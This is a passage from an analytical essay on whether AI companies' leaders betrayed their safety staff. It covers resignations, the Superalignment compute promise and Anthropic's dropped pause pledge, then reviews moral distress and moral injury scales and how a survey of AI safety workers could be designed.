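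Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that she did not think advertising was immoral, but that she had "deep reservations" about the company's strategy. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig feared that these assurances would not last, because the new business gave OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". She expected the company to break those rules but did not claim that it already had. If it later did, her former colleagues would have a better case for betrayal than she had when she left.

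Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, was not one of its safety staff. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic because he thought it more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He still considered Anthropic's efforts genuine when he left, but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Although he accused both employers of acting irresponsibly, his alarm was about the whole industry. He thought his leaders meant well and were trapped in a race, so he was not describing a betrayal like Agamemnon's of Achilles.

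David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic in October. His job overlapped with the hypothetical evaluator's. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as people who are "smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but the company as "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He did not write that anyone had made him mislead the public.

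Robinson's complaint is mainly about strategy. OpenAI had long relied on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, finding its problems and improving the safeguards. 第一财经's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026) reports his argument that this becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, because each failure can do more damage. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection stop one person's error from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security for its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

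Robinson's account could still support a charge of betrayal. Shay's veterans complained of officers who exposed them to needless risk, which an officer can do through haste as well as malice. If OpenAI's leaders knew their pace was causing avoidable accidents and did not slow down, calling this a strategy would not excuse them. But the people at risk would mostly be the public. Robinson does not describe leaders who sacrificed their own safety staff, and his generous words about colleagues suggest disappointment more than lost trust.

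Kokotajlo, who resigned a month before Leike, told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition to a California AI safety bill was "in some sense" a "betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". The plan was to evaluate long-term risks, persuade companies to make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and use the results as a model for laws. If OpenAI's leaders agreed to this plan and then opposed the kind of law it was meant to produce, his complaint is more than a disagreement. But a plan among colleagues is less definite than a promise, and a company can support regulation in general while opposing a particular bill. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and would continue to engage with governments.

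### The computing power promised for Superalignment

OpenAI made its best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, in the announcement *Introducing Superalignment*. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, after Leike had left, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the Superalignment team had never received close to this amount. People familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

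The wording of the promise makes a breach harder to prove than it may seem. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it bought later. It also had four years to provide it and published no yearly schedule. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by the date of the announcement, it would have to provide 20 by July 2027, or five a year if it spread them evenly. On an even schedule, it would have provided about four units by the time Leike resigned ten months later. But it could have provided only one by then and still kept its promise by supplying the other 19 by July 2027.

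In the announcement, OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after Leike's departure, but Kokotajlo said some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. Any computing power they used for those projects might fairly count towards the total.

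This is a good defence against the charge that OpenAI had already broken the letter of its promise by May 2024, but a poor answer to the researchers. They had reason to read a public announcement of 20% as a sign that the company would prioritise their requests. If their leaders refused those requests while the announcement was still attracting praise and job applicants, the researchers could reasonably feel deceived. Altman responded to Leike's posts by agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it, but he did not explain what had happened to the computing power.

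This complaint comes closer than any other on record to meeting Shay's test. People with authority made the promise, and OpenAI itself described the stakes as extremely high. The evidence that leaders broke their word is weaker, because it rests largely on Kahn's unnamed sources. Full figures for what the work received by July 2027 would settle much of the argument, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

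In February 2026 OpenAI closed another group with a similar purpose, a seven-person "mission alignment" team created in 2024 to help keep the company to its founding mission of benefiting humanity, according to Tech Brew. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said that the research was "wrapping up". Closing a team betrays its members only if leaders had promised to keep it or lied about why they closed it.

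### Anthropic's pledge to halt development

Anthropic's change to its safety pledge is better documented. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could not meet the safety standards a more powerful model required. In February 2026 it removed the pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry, leaving everyone less safe.

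Anthropic's pledge had always been conditional. The 2023 policy allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were building AI recklessly. A later version added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Staff who read these passages knew that the company might cite the behaviour of others as a reason to relax its rules.

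Anthropic also withdrew the pledge openly and gave its reasons, so staff who objected could argue or resign, and prospective staff could decline to join. Keeping the pledge on paper while secretly breaking it would have denied them those choices. A company must be able to revise a safety policy as it learns more.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for removing the pledge, yet the pledge was most valuable when stopping would hurt the company and rivals would carry on. An alignment researcher who turned down a job elsewhere because of the pledge could fairly say that she had relied on it. Advance notice of a change does not give her back the years she spent at the company, and her shares may make it expensive to leave now.

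Whether dropping the pledge was a betrayal depends on what Anthropic's leaders believed in 2023. If they sincerely meant to stop and later changed their minds about the effects of stopping alone, they broke faith with some of their staff but did not deceive them. If they had always expected to drop the pledge once it became inconvenient, they used it to win trust they did not deserve. Nothing on the public record shows that they expected this. Shay's definition might cover even a sincere change of mind, since a soldier can feel betrayed by an officer who honestly decides to abandon a commitment, but the case for betrayal is then weaker.

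### Employees whom OpenAI dismissed

Punishing someone for raising a safety concern would be a clearer betrayal than either disputed promise, particularly at a company that invites employees to raise concerns. People have suspected OpenAI of doing this at least twice, and the company has denied it both times.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false", CNN reported.

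In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on access to sensitive information and destroyed the trust its work requires, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). It denied dismissing them for reporting safety problems. Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret. But he argued that the kind of information mattered a great deal, and that OpenAI had not said enough about the information involved to justify such a damaging step.

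Achiam's objection is sensible. A researcher who copied a model's design for a competitor and one who showed a regulator evidence of a cover-up would both have "mishandled" information, but only the second could complain of betrayal. Outsiders cannot tell whether the three researchers resemble the first, the second or neither. Their former colleagues may not know either, and even if the company does not punish dissent, uncertainty about whether it does can damage trust.

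### Leaders who agree with their critics

AI executives often say that their safety critics have a point. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and for governments to make international coordination a top priority. That same month, Altman told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

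Two senior Anthropic researchers backed Coxon while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, though he thought the risk from current models was low. In the fuller text that Newport quotes, Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, said in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan.

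Their posts make it hard to argue that Anthropic hides the general danger from its staff. They also suggest that senior people there can criticise the company's position in public and keep their jobs, at least when they add that the company is doing its best. A junior evaluator might not feel as safe criticising a particular release.

An employee whose leaders have told her that AI could kill everyone cannot say they betrayed her by deceiving her about the risk, but she can still say they betrayed her by imposing a risk they admitted was unacceptable. paddo notes that after agreeing with Coxon, Amodei published a plan to keep building, and concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. Someone who shares Coxon's view may find it harder to forgive a leader who understands the danger and continues than one who doesn't understand it.

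Amodei would answer that a company can reduce the danger by staying in the race and behaving well. This answer is more persuasive if the company sometimes gives up an advantage. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

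The delay will probably do little directly to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives a median forecast of two to three days' postponement. Smaller experiments continue, and Anthropic can use what it learns from them when training begins.

On the question of betrayal, though, what the delay shows about Anthropic's leaders matters more than its effect on the world. They slowed down without a crisis to force them, nine months after giving up their pledge to stop when they could not control the risks. This is some evidence that safety had not been just a slogan to them. The delay also weakens their argument against stopping alone, since they evidently believe Anthropic can withstand losing six weeks. Critics could fairly ask why they removed a binding pledge if they were willing to delay voluntarily. Amodei could reply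 that Anthropic can withstand a six-week delay but not an indefinite halt.

### Whether the evaluator's leaders betrayed her

The hypothetical evaluator's case meets Shay's conditions about authority and stakes. If her leaders really thought the existing safeguards were good enough, they may have made a terrible mistake, but they did not betray her. She could expect them to take her evidence seriously, but they could do that and still disagree with her.

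The answer changes if the leaders' stated reasons were not their real ones. Suppose the company had promised not to release a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If the leaders privately agreed with her that the safeguards fell short, but released the model anyway because a competitor was about to launch, they broke the company's promise and made her work look like a check that the model had passed. She would then have a strong complaint under all three of Shay's conditions.

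She may never find out which of these happened. General statements about the dangers of AI, however frank, would not help her find out. It would be more useful if her leaders explained in writing why they thought the safeguards would hold. She would then have less reason to suspect betrayal, even if she still disagreed.

### The limits of resignation letters

These accounts all come from people who chose to explain why they left. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or collective statement from the leading companies since 2023. The many signatures on the July 2026 letter suggest that many worried people have stayed. Others left quietly. Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that about 16 of some 30 OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained, but told Goldman that he could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving.

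The people most damaged by a betrayal may be especially unlikely to speak about it publicly. Shay would expect them to distrust others and withdraw. Before OpenAI changed its exit agreements in 2024, some may also have kept quiet to protect their equity. The public record could therefore make betrayal look rarer than it is. It could also make betrayal look more common, since employees who are content seldom publish letters saying so.

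Some readers also distrust those who speak up because they may have a financial stake in the company. After Robinson's essay appeared, 凤凰网 reported, one commenter proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The request is fair, though a rich person can have an honest objection. Coxon, at least, gave up equity by leaving, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of it vested.

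Even a sincere witness sees only part of a company. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall found Robinson a useful guide because he had not come from Silicon Valley and had worked close to the teams building the models. But Marshall also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions in his three years there. Marshall noted that Robinson knew announcing a resignation from an AI company had become something of a cliché. That familiar form makes it harder to tell how much of a letter describes the writer's own experience and how much follows earlier letters.

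These statements also give reasons for leaving rather than symptoms, and a few public sentences are not enough to diagnose anyone. Sharma planned to study poetry, which might be a retreat from a painful experience or just something he wanted to do. Kokotajlo spoke of betrayal and regretted not leaving OpenAI sooner, but he also said that he did not regret joining, had learned useful things there and had probably made a positive difference.

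## What the measurement scales record and whether they suit AI company staff

A questionnaire could show how common moral distress or moral injury is among safety staff, because everyone on a team would answer the same questions, including those who would never write a public resignation letter. Many exist, and VanderWeele and colleagues cite a review that found 22 for the armed forces alone. But no published study appears to have used any of the main scales with AI staff or other software workers. Almost all the evidence about how well the scales work comes from health workers, service members, veterans and first responders.

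### Scales for moral distress

Mary Corley and colleagues published the Moral Distress Scale in 2001 for intensive care nurses. Nurses read a list of situations and rated, on seven-point scales, how often each one arose and how much it distressed them. *Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version* reports that the list had 32 situations, while *The Swedish translation and cultural adaptation of the Measure of Moral Distress* reports 38. Ann Hamric and others later cut the list to 21, used five-point ratings, and wrote six parallel versions for different health professions.

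The revised scale dealt mostly with events at the bedside and missed many causes in the team or wider organisation. In 2019 Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues replaced it with the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, introduced in *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress*. They drew on 22 earlier studies, 301 situations respondents had written in, 209 causes raised in hospital consultations about moral distress, and 14 recent publications. The new scale has 27 situations and one version for all health professions.

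A respondent rates how often each of 27 situations occurs and how distressing it is, each from 0 to 4. Researchers multiply the two ratings for each situation and add up the results, for a maximum total of 432.

Epstein and colleagues tested the scale on 653 staff at two academic medical centres. Nurses averaged 112 and doctors 96. Staff who were considering leaving their jobs averaged 168, compared with 94 for those who were not, and scores were lower among staff who rated their hospital's ethical climate more highly. These results are what one would expect if the scale measures moral distress. But they do not show which scores are worrying, and *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* notes that researchers have no benchmark for a high or low total. A nurse who scores 150 has more moral distress than most of her colleagues in Epstein's study, but the score alone does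 not show whether she needs help.

The scale is also meant to show where distress comes from. According to *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians*, eight of the situations concern the system, six concern the patient, and the other 13, split into two groups, concern the team. *Moral distress measurement in animal care workers* points out that some situations belong to more than one group. In *Psychometric testing of the Swedish version of the measure of moral distress*, the system score correlated at 0.78 with one of the two team scores, so people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. An AI company could not rely on such scores alone to tell whether its staff were distressed by its leaders or by their own teams.

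Lucia Wocial, who objected to wide definitions of moral distress, and Michael Weaver published a much simpler scale, the Moral Distress Thermometer, in 2013. A person marks a single number from 0 to 10. An AI company could use it every week, with little or no rewriting for a new occupation. But a mark of 8 does not show what caused the distress. An evaluator who was exhausted, or furious about her pay, might mark the same number as one whose managers had overruled her.

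### The evaluator's score on three items

The three situations below adapt the Measure of Moral Distress to the hypothetical evaluator's job. The wording and her answers are invented, and nobody has validated the items.

| Situation | Frequency (0–4) | Distress (0–4) | Frequency × distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have too little time to test a model properly before its release | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Leaders release a model whose safeguards I believe are inadequate | 1 | 4 | 4 |
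| I work on a public document that leaves out something readers ought to know | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Her total is 6 + 4 + 6 = 16, out of a possible 48. Comparing it with the nurses' average of 112 would be wrong, because that average is based on 27 other situations.

The release distressed her more than anything else on the list, but it adds the least to her score because it happened only once. A colleague who very often has to fill in a mildly bothersome form would also score 4 for it (4 × 1). This is a serious fault in a scale for AI companies, where the gravest decisions may come only a few times a year.

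Multiplying the ratings can also hide a change in one person. Suppose the company releases another model over her objections, and she now rates the frequency as 2. She has started to go numb, so she also rates her distress as 2. Her score is still 4, even though the events have become more common and her numbness is a warning sign in the crescendo model of moral distress. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the two ratings separately, since they have already collected them.

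People who fill in the *Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP)* must rate how distressed a situation would make them even if they have never experienced it. That rating does not affect their total, because it is multiplied by a frequency of 0. An evaluator who dreads her first dispute over a release would score 0 for it. This is reasonable if researchers want to count only what has happened, but the total cannot measure the anticipatory distress that Campbell and colleagues described.

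A situation missing from the questionnaire's list adds nothing to the total score. The questionnaire ends with an open question where people can describe other situations, as *Translation and validation of the Japanese version* explains. For AI staff, those answers might be more useful than the total, at least until someone finds out which situations belong on the list.

### Scales for moral injury

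William Nash and colleagues published the Moral Injury Events Scale in 2013. People rate each of its nine statements from 1 to 6. The researchers tested it on two groups of US Marines, of 533 and 503 people. *Assessment of Moral Injury in Veterans and Active Duty Military Personnel* classes it as a measure of both events and symptoms, although its name mentions only events.

The scale's main weakness is that it mixes exposure with outcome. It includes a statement that the person acted against her own moral code, which is an exposure, and another that she is troubled by having done so, which is an outcome. A third, that she feels betrayed by leaders she once trusted, combines what the leaders did with how she feels about it. A high total may therefore mean that a person went through more than others did, or that she was more affected by it. Researchers need to tell these apart to find out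 whether overruling safety staff harms them.

Researchers also disagree about how many things the scale measures. Nash and colleagues found two groups of statements, one about transgressions and one about betrayal. Later researchers have often split the first group into the person's own transgressions and other people's, making three groups in total.

Litz, Plouffe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury*, set out to measure the outcome separately. They drafted about 300 statements from interviews with service members, veterans and the people who care for them, then reduced these to 14. They left out the typical symptoms of PTSD and depression so that the scale would add something to existing ones.

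On the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, respondents first report whether they have been through an event that went against their values, and whether it involved something they did or failed to do, something they saw, or something another person did that affected them directly. Thinking of the worst event, they then rate how much they have agreed with each of 14 statements over the past month, from 0 to 4. Seven statements concern shame, such as "I blame myself", and seven concern broken trust, such as "I lost trust in others". The total score ranges from 0 to 56. Further questions cover how much the experience has disrupted their work, friendships and family life.

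Separate scores for shame and broken trust would be useful at an AI company, because an evaluator who blames herself needs different help from one whose leaders deceived her. But the two scores correlated at 0.45 among Australian service members and veterans and at 0.85 among American ones, so in the American sample they measured much the same thing. The American group had seen far more combat, and Litz and colleagues suggest that people who have been through many events of both kinds may no longer have distinct symptoms. If so, separate scores might work well for office staff, but this is an untested guess.

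Another result from the American survey suggests that the scale also picks up ordinary distress. Seventy people who had not been through a morally injurious event answered the same statements about some other stressful experience. Their average score was 21, which is well above zero, though much lower than the average of 34 among people who had been through such an event.

*The Moral Injury and Distress Scale* (2023) introduced a scale with a similar purpose, tested on 1,232 veterans, health workers and first responders. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS) explains in *Moral Injury and Distress Scale (MIDS)* (2024) that six questions cover what the person did, failed to do or witnessed, and how much it bothered her. Anyone who reports such an experience then rates 18 possible reactions from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 72. The researchers found that all 18 reactions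 formed a single group, and they use one total where Litz and colleagues use two scores.

The exposure questions have no separate category for being betrayed, so an AI evaluator whose leaders deceived her would have to decide whether that counts as something she witnessed. If she decides it doesn't and reports no other exposure, she scores zero for all 18 reactions, however badly the deception affected her.

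The questionnaire that VanderWeele and colleagues published in 2025 follows their broad definition of moral injury. Six statements cover the parts of that definition, such as that an experience has made the person question the goodness of institutions. The seventh statement is that she is still troubled by what happened. If she agrees even "somewhat" with any of the first six, she counts as having some form of moral trauma. If she is also still troubled, and the event is far enough in the past, she counts as having a moral injury. She then rates ten symptoms from 0 to 10, including guilt, anger, powerlessness and loss of meaning, and answers questions about how long the problems have lasted and how much they interfere with her life.

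The disillusioned salesperson could cross this low threshold by agreeing "somewhat" with a single statement and still being troubled a year later. *Moral orienting systems* describes the history of moral injury scales as a tension between precision and breadth, and this questionnaire is at the broad end. VanderWeele and colleagues had not tested it when they published it. They also accept that older scales will often be better for studying nurses under institutional constraints, and those scales may be better for studying evaluators too.

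### A health workers' scale and its cut-off

*Identifying Moral Injury in Healthcare Professionals* (Mantri, Lawson and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly the difficulties of moving a scale from one occupation to another. It rewords a ten-statement military scale to suit hospitals. The statements cover betrayal, guilt, shame, trust, meaning, forgiveness and religious faith. People rate each one from 1 to 10, so totals run from 10 to 100.

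Mantri and colleagues tested the new version on 181 staff of Duke University's health system in North Carolina, 71% of them doctors. They also asked whether these feelings caused problems at work, at home or in relationships. They set the cut-off at a total score of 36, which best separated people with at least moderate problems of this kind from the rest.

The cut-off finds most of the people who are struggling, since 36 of the 43 impaired participants reached it. But 50 of the 86 people who reached it had no more than mild problems. The paper gives the scale's specificity, the share of unimpaired people who score below the cut-off, as 93%. By its own counts, however, the figure is 64% (87 of 137). The average score in the sample was 36.8, so a typical member of staff at these hospitals was above the cut-off.

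Studies in other countries use different cut-offs. Vlckova, Janouskova and Bankovska-Motlova (2025), in *Psychometric properties of the Czech moral injury symptom scale*, give 42, and *Psychometric properties of the moral injury symptom scale among Chinese health professionals* gives 50. *Moral distress and moral injury among nurses in German acute inpatient care* uses 28.5, on a version with nine statements. *Validation of the German Version of the Moral Injury Symptom* had dropped one statement because it fitted so poorly with the others. The Czech statements also fell into four groups, and the American ones into three. An evaluator at an AI company who scored 40 would have a clinically significant moral injury by the American standard but not by the Czech or Chinese one.

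Another problem is that people get more points for disagreeing with a statement that their religious faith has grown stronger since the experience. An atheist who strongly disagrees because they have no faith to strengthen gets the full 10 points, more than a quarter of the American cut-off score. More than half of those who abandoned the Duke survey had no religious affiliation, compared with a quarter of those who finished it.

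In *Assessing moral injury in health care workers living in secular societies*, Fradley, Sirois and colleagues (2025) considered the existing scales unsuitable for secular countries such as the United Kingdom, so they wrote a new ten-item scale and gave it to 858 health workers. The Moral Injury Outcome Scale also assumes religious belief, though to a lesser extent, since one of its 14 statements is "I no longer believe there is a higher power". This statement had the weakest connection with the others, but Litz and colleagues kept it because they needed it to cover beliefs about life's meaning and purpose. Researchers could avoid the problem at an AI company by asking whether the experience had changed what staff believe, without assuming that they once believed in God.

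### How a score becomes a case

There is no accepted diagnostic interview for moral injury, so researchers cannot check a questionnaire against one, as psychiatrists can for depression. They have had to find other ways of deciding how high a score must be to indicate moral injury.

In *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans*, Litz, Walker and colleagues gave the Moral Injury Outcome Scale to a representative sample of 3,002 American veterans. They counted veterans as having a moral injury if they scored at least one and a half standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a total of 31 or more. Totals of 26 to 30 counted as moral distress. By this definition, 5.9% of all veterans had a moral injury, as did 13.1% of those who had been through a morally injurious event.

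Veterans above the cut-off had much more depression, loneliness and difficulty in daily life than those below it, so the cut-off is not arbitrary. But it identifies scores that are unusually high for veterans, and nobody knows whether a total of 31, which meets that standard, would be unusual among evaluators. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* reports an earlier cut-off of 37 from an Australian sample, so a person who scores 33 has a moral injury by the newer rule but not by the older one.

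One person's score can also change considerably within a week. Litz and colleagues gave the Outcome Scale to 18 Israeli service members and veterans twice, a week apart, and removed one unusual result. For the other 17, nearly all differences between the two scores could be expected to fall within about nine points in either direction. The band for moral distress is only five points wide, so a person could go from 25, which is below it, to 31, which counts as moral injury, without any real change in her condition. The nine-point figure is uncertain because the test included so few people, but it is a good reason not to judge an employee by one score.

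The cut-off score on the Moral Injury and Distress Scale is based on other conditions. ISTSS's *Background on Moral Injury* describes a study of 645 people who had been exposed to a morally injurious event. A total of 27 most efficiently identified those with serious symptoms of PTSD or depression, severe guilt, or trouble functioning. About 70% of people above this cut-off had serious symptoms of PTSD or depression, and about half had severe guilt or trouble functioning. This makes the scale useful for finding people who need help, but it does much less to show that they have a separate condition called moral injury, because the cut-off was chosen partly to find PTSD and depression.

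### Overlap with burnout and depression

In the Duke sample, the health workers' scale correlated nearly as strongly with burnout (0.57) as with another scale for moral injury (0.65). Its correlation with depression was lower, at 0.35.

The newer scales overlap more with depression and PTSD. For the American group in the 2022 study, the Outcome Scale correlated 0.62 with depression and 0.73 with PTSD symptoms, even though its designers had removed the symptoms typical of both. The correlations for the Moral Injury and Distress Scale are 0.60 and 0.67.

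These figures do not prove that moral injury is the same thing as depression. A better test is whether moral injury scores help predict how well people function after accounting for depression. The 2022 paper did not include this test, which Litz and colleagues were still planning. ISTSS reports that the Moral Injury and Distress Scale explained 9% of the variation in functioning, whereas older scales explained little more than 1%. But the older scales measured only exposure to events, so the comparison shows, as expected, that symptoms predict poor functioning better than events do.

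Borges and colleagues have a different objection to the Outcome Scale and the Moral Injury and Distress Scale. They point out that a person who strongly agrees with "I blame myself" is rated closer to having a moral injury, whether or not she is right to blame herself. The evaluator's score rises if she regrets her part in a misleading report and falls if she stops caring. A company that aimed to lower scores could do so by employing people who are less easily troubled.

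Brown and Solbakk make a related complaint that research on moral distress has concentrated on what triggers distress and neglected what it is like. None of the items in the worked example would establish whether the evaluator felt both obliged to delay the release and unable to do so. A researcher could ask her this in one extra question, which would help separate moral distress from irritation at a bad decision.

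### Which items would make sense at an AI company

A questionnaire for safety staff could use some existing items unchanged, but others would need new wording or have no equivalent in safety work. The wordings in this table are only illustrations.

| Subject of the existing item | Suitability | Possible wording for AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling betrayed by leaders one once trusted | Carries over | I feel betrayed by senior leaders of this company whom I once trusted |
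| Loss of trust in other people | Carries over | No change |
| Blaming oneself | Carries over | No change |
| Having more patients than one can safely care for | Needs rewriting | My team has too few people to test models as thoroughly as safety requires |
| Guilt at failing to save someone from injury or death | Needs rewriting | I feel guilty that I did not do more to reduce a serious risk to the public |
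| Shame about the care one gave to patients | Needs rewriting | I am ashamed of something I did or did not do in my safety work |
| Continuing aggressive treatment because a family insists on it | Does not carry over | None |
| Killing or other conduct in combat | Does not carry over | None |

The items about feelings transfer most easily because they do not mention a workplace, but the word "leaders" is vague in a large company. An evaluator may trust the head of her team but not the chief executive, so a questionnaire should specify the level of management.

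Rewriting an item can change what it measures. A nurse with too many patients can see who is waiting, while an evaluator with too little time knows only that she may have missed something. Both may be distressed, but there is no reason to expect the same rating to mean the same thing. Moving a scale from a hospital to an AI company is a bigger change than moving it between hospitals in different countries, and even that required new cut-offs for the health workers' scale and, in Germany, the removal of a statement.

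The dietitians' study is a modest example of how to prepare a scale for a new profession. Before using the Measure of Moral Distress, the researchers asked three dietitians to think aloud as they answered it, to check whether the items were relevant and easy to understand, and then ran a pilot. Three interviews would be too few for AI staff, whose work is much further from nursing than dietitians' work is, but the method takes little effort and would expose badly worded items early.

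The Moral Injury Outcome Scale is probably the best existing scale to start with. *Moral injury in animal care workers* used it for another occupation outside medicine and the armed forces because it records events separately from their effects and does not depend on a military setting. *Validation of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale in acute care nurses* also examined it in a civilian workplace. To measure moral distress, AI companies would need a new list of situations but could keep the separate ratings for frequency and distress.

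### A study of safety staff

Researchers could write that list by collecting situations from the people who face them, as Epstein and colleagues did to improve theirs. They would interview evaluators, alignment researchers, safeguards analysts and policy staff at several companies, turn the answers into items, and test the items on a different group. The interviews should include people who like their jobs, so that the list doesn't contain only the complaints of people who don't.

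The survey would then need a comparison group, and product engineers at the same companies are the obvious choice. Both groups could answer the Outcome Scale, but their exposure is harder to compare because an engineer who never sees the results of dangerous-capability tests has fewer chances to object to them. Researchers should therefore also compare safety staff with each other, to see whether those whose advice leaders rejected are worse off than those whose advice leaders followed.

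Researchers normally want about 64 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them, and about 250 in each for a difference half that size. Few companies are likely to have 250 safety staff willing to take part, so several would have to join the same study. The study would also have to record each person's role and type of employer, to avoid a weakness of Greenberg's survey, whose figures combine AI safety with other causes.

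Surveys must include people who have left, because those in most distress may be the first to go. Suppose three members of a team of ten score 168 on the Measure of Moral Distress, the average for hospital staff who were thinking of leaving, and the other seven score 94, the average for those who were not. The team's average is about 116. If the three resign, it falls to 94, and the company may conclude that morale has improved even though no one's score has changed. Researchers could reduce this problem by enrolling people while they are employed and continuing to survey them at a private address after they leave. They should also ask why people left, since many will have done so just because they found a better job.

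Burnout and depression need their own questionnaires. The Duke researchers used the 22-item Maslach Burnout Inventory, the standard measure for health workers, and a nine-item depression questionnaire. With these and a record of working hours, researchers could check whether moral distress predicts resignation or poor functioning among people who are equally tired. If it does not, a company would have little reason to measure it separately.

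A single survey could not show whether a dispute over a release came before the distress. Researchers would do better to survey staff roughly a month before a planned release, a month after it, and again six months later. The first survey would record how much distress staff felt before the dispute, and the later ones would show whether any distress lasted, as the definitions of moral injury require. The Outcome Scale covers the past month, so it suits this timetable. Researchers should ask about events soon after they happen, before later symptoms can change how people report them. They would also need to repeat the surveys over several releases to find out whether moral residue builds up.

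The hardest part of surveying AI staff would be protecting their identities. A company may have only one policy analyst who joined in a certain year and used to work on biological risks, so a few answers could identify her. In their American survey, Litz and colleagues asked for age ranges to make people harder to identify. A study of AI staff should also use ranges for length of service and publish no results for groups smaller than about ten. The Outcome Scale also has space for people to describe their worst event in their own words. At an AI company, that description could identify the writer or reveal confidential information about a model, so it should remain optional, and researchers should not quote it without permission.

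An independent university team should run the survey and keep the answers, and employers should see only combined results. Staff would also need a written promise from their company that taking part does not breach their confidentiality agreements. Researchers can ask each participant to create a private code, which connects that person's answers over time without storing a name. People sometimes forget their codes, so some answers would be lost.

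These protections have a drawback. If results from several companies are published only in combined form, good treatment of safety staff at most of them may hide bad treatment at one. Researchers could agree in advance to publish separate figures for any company with enough participants, but some companies might then refuse to take part, and those might be the ones that treat their safety staff worst.
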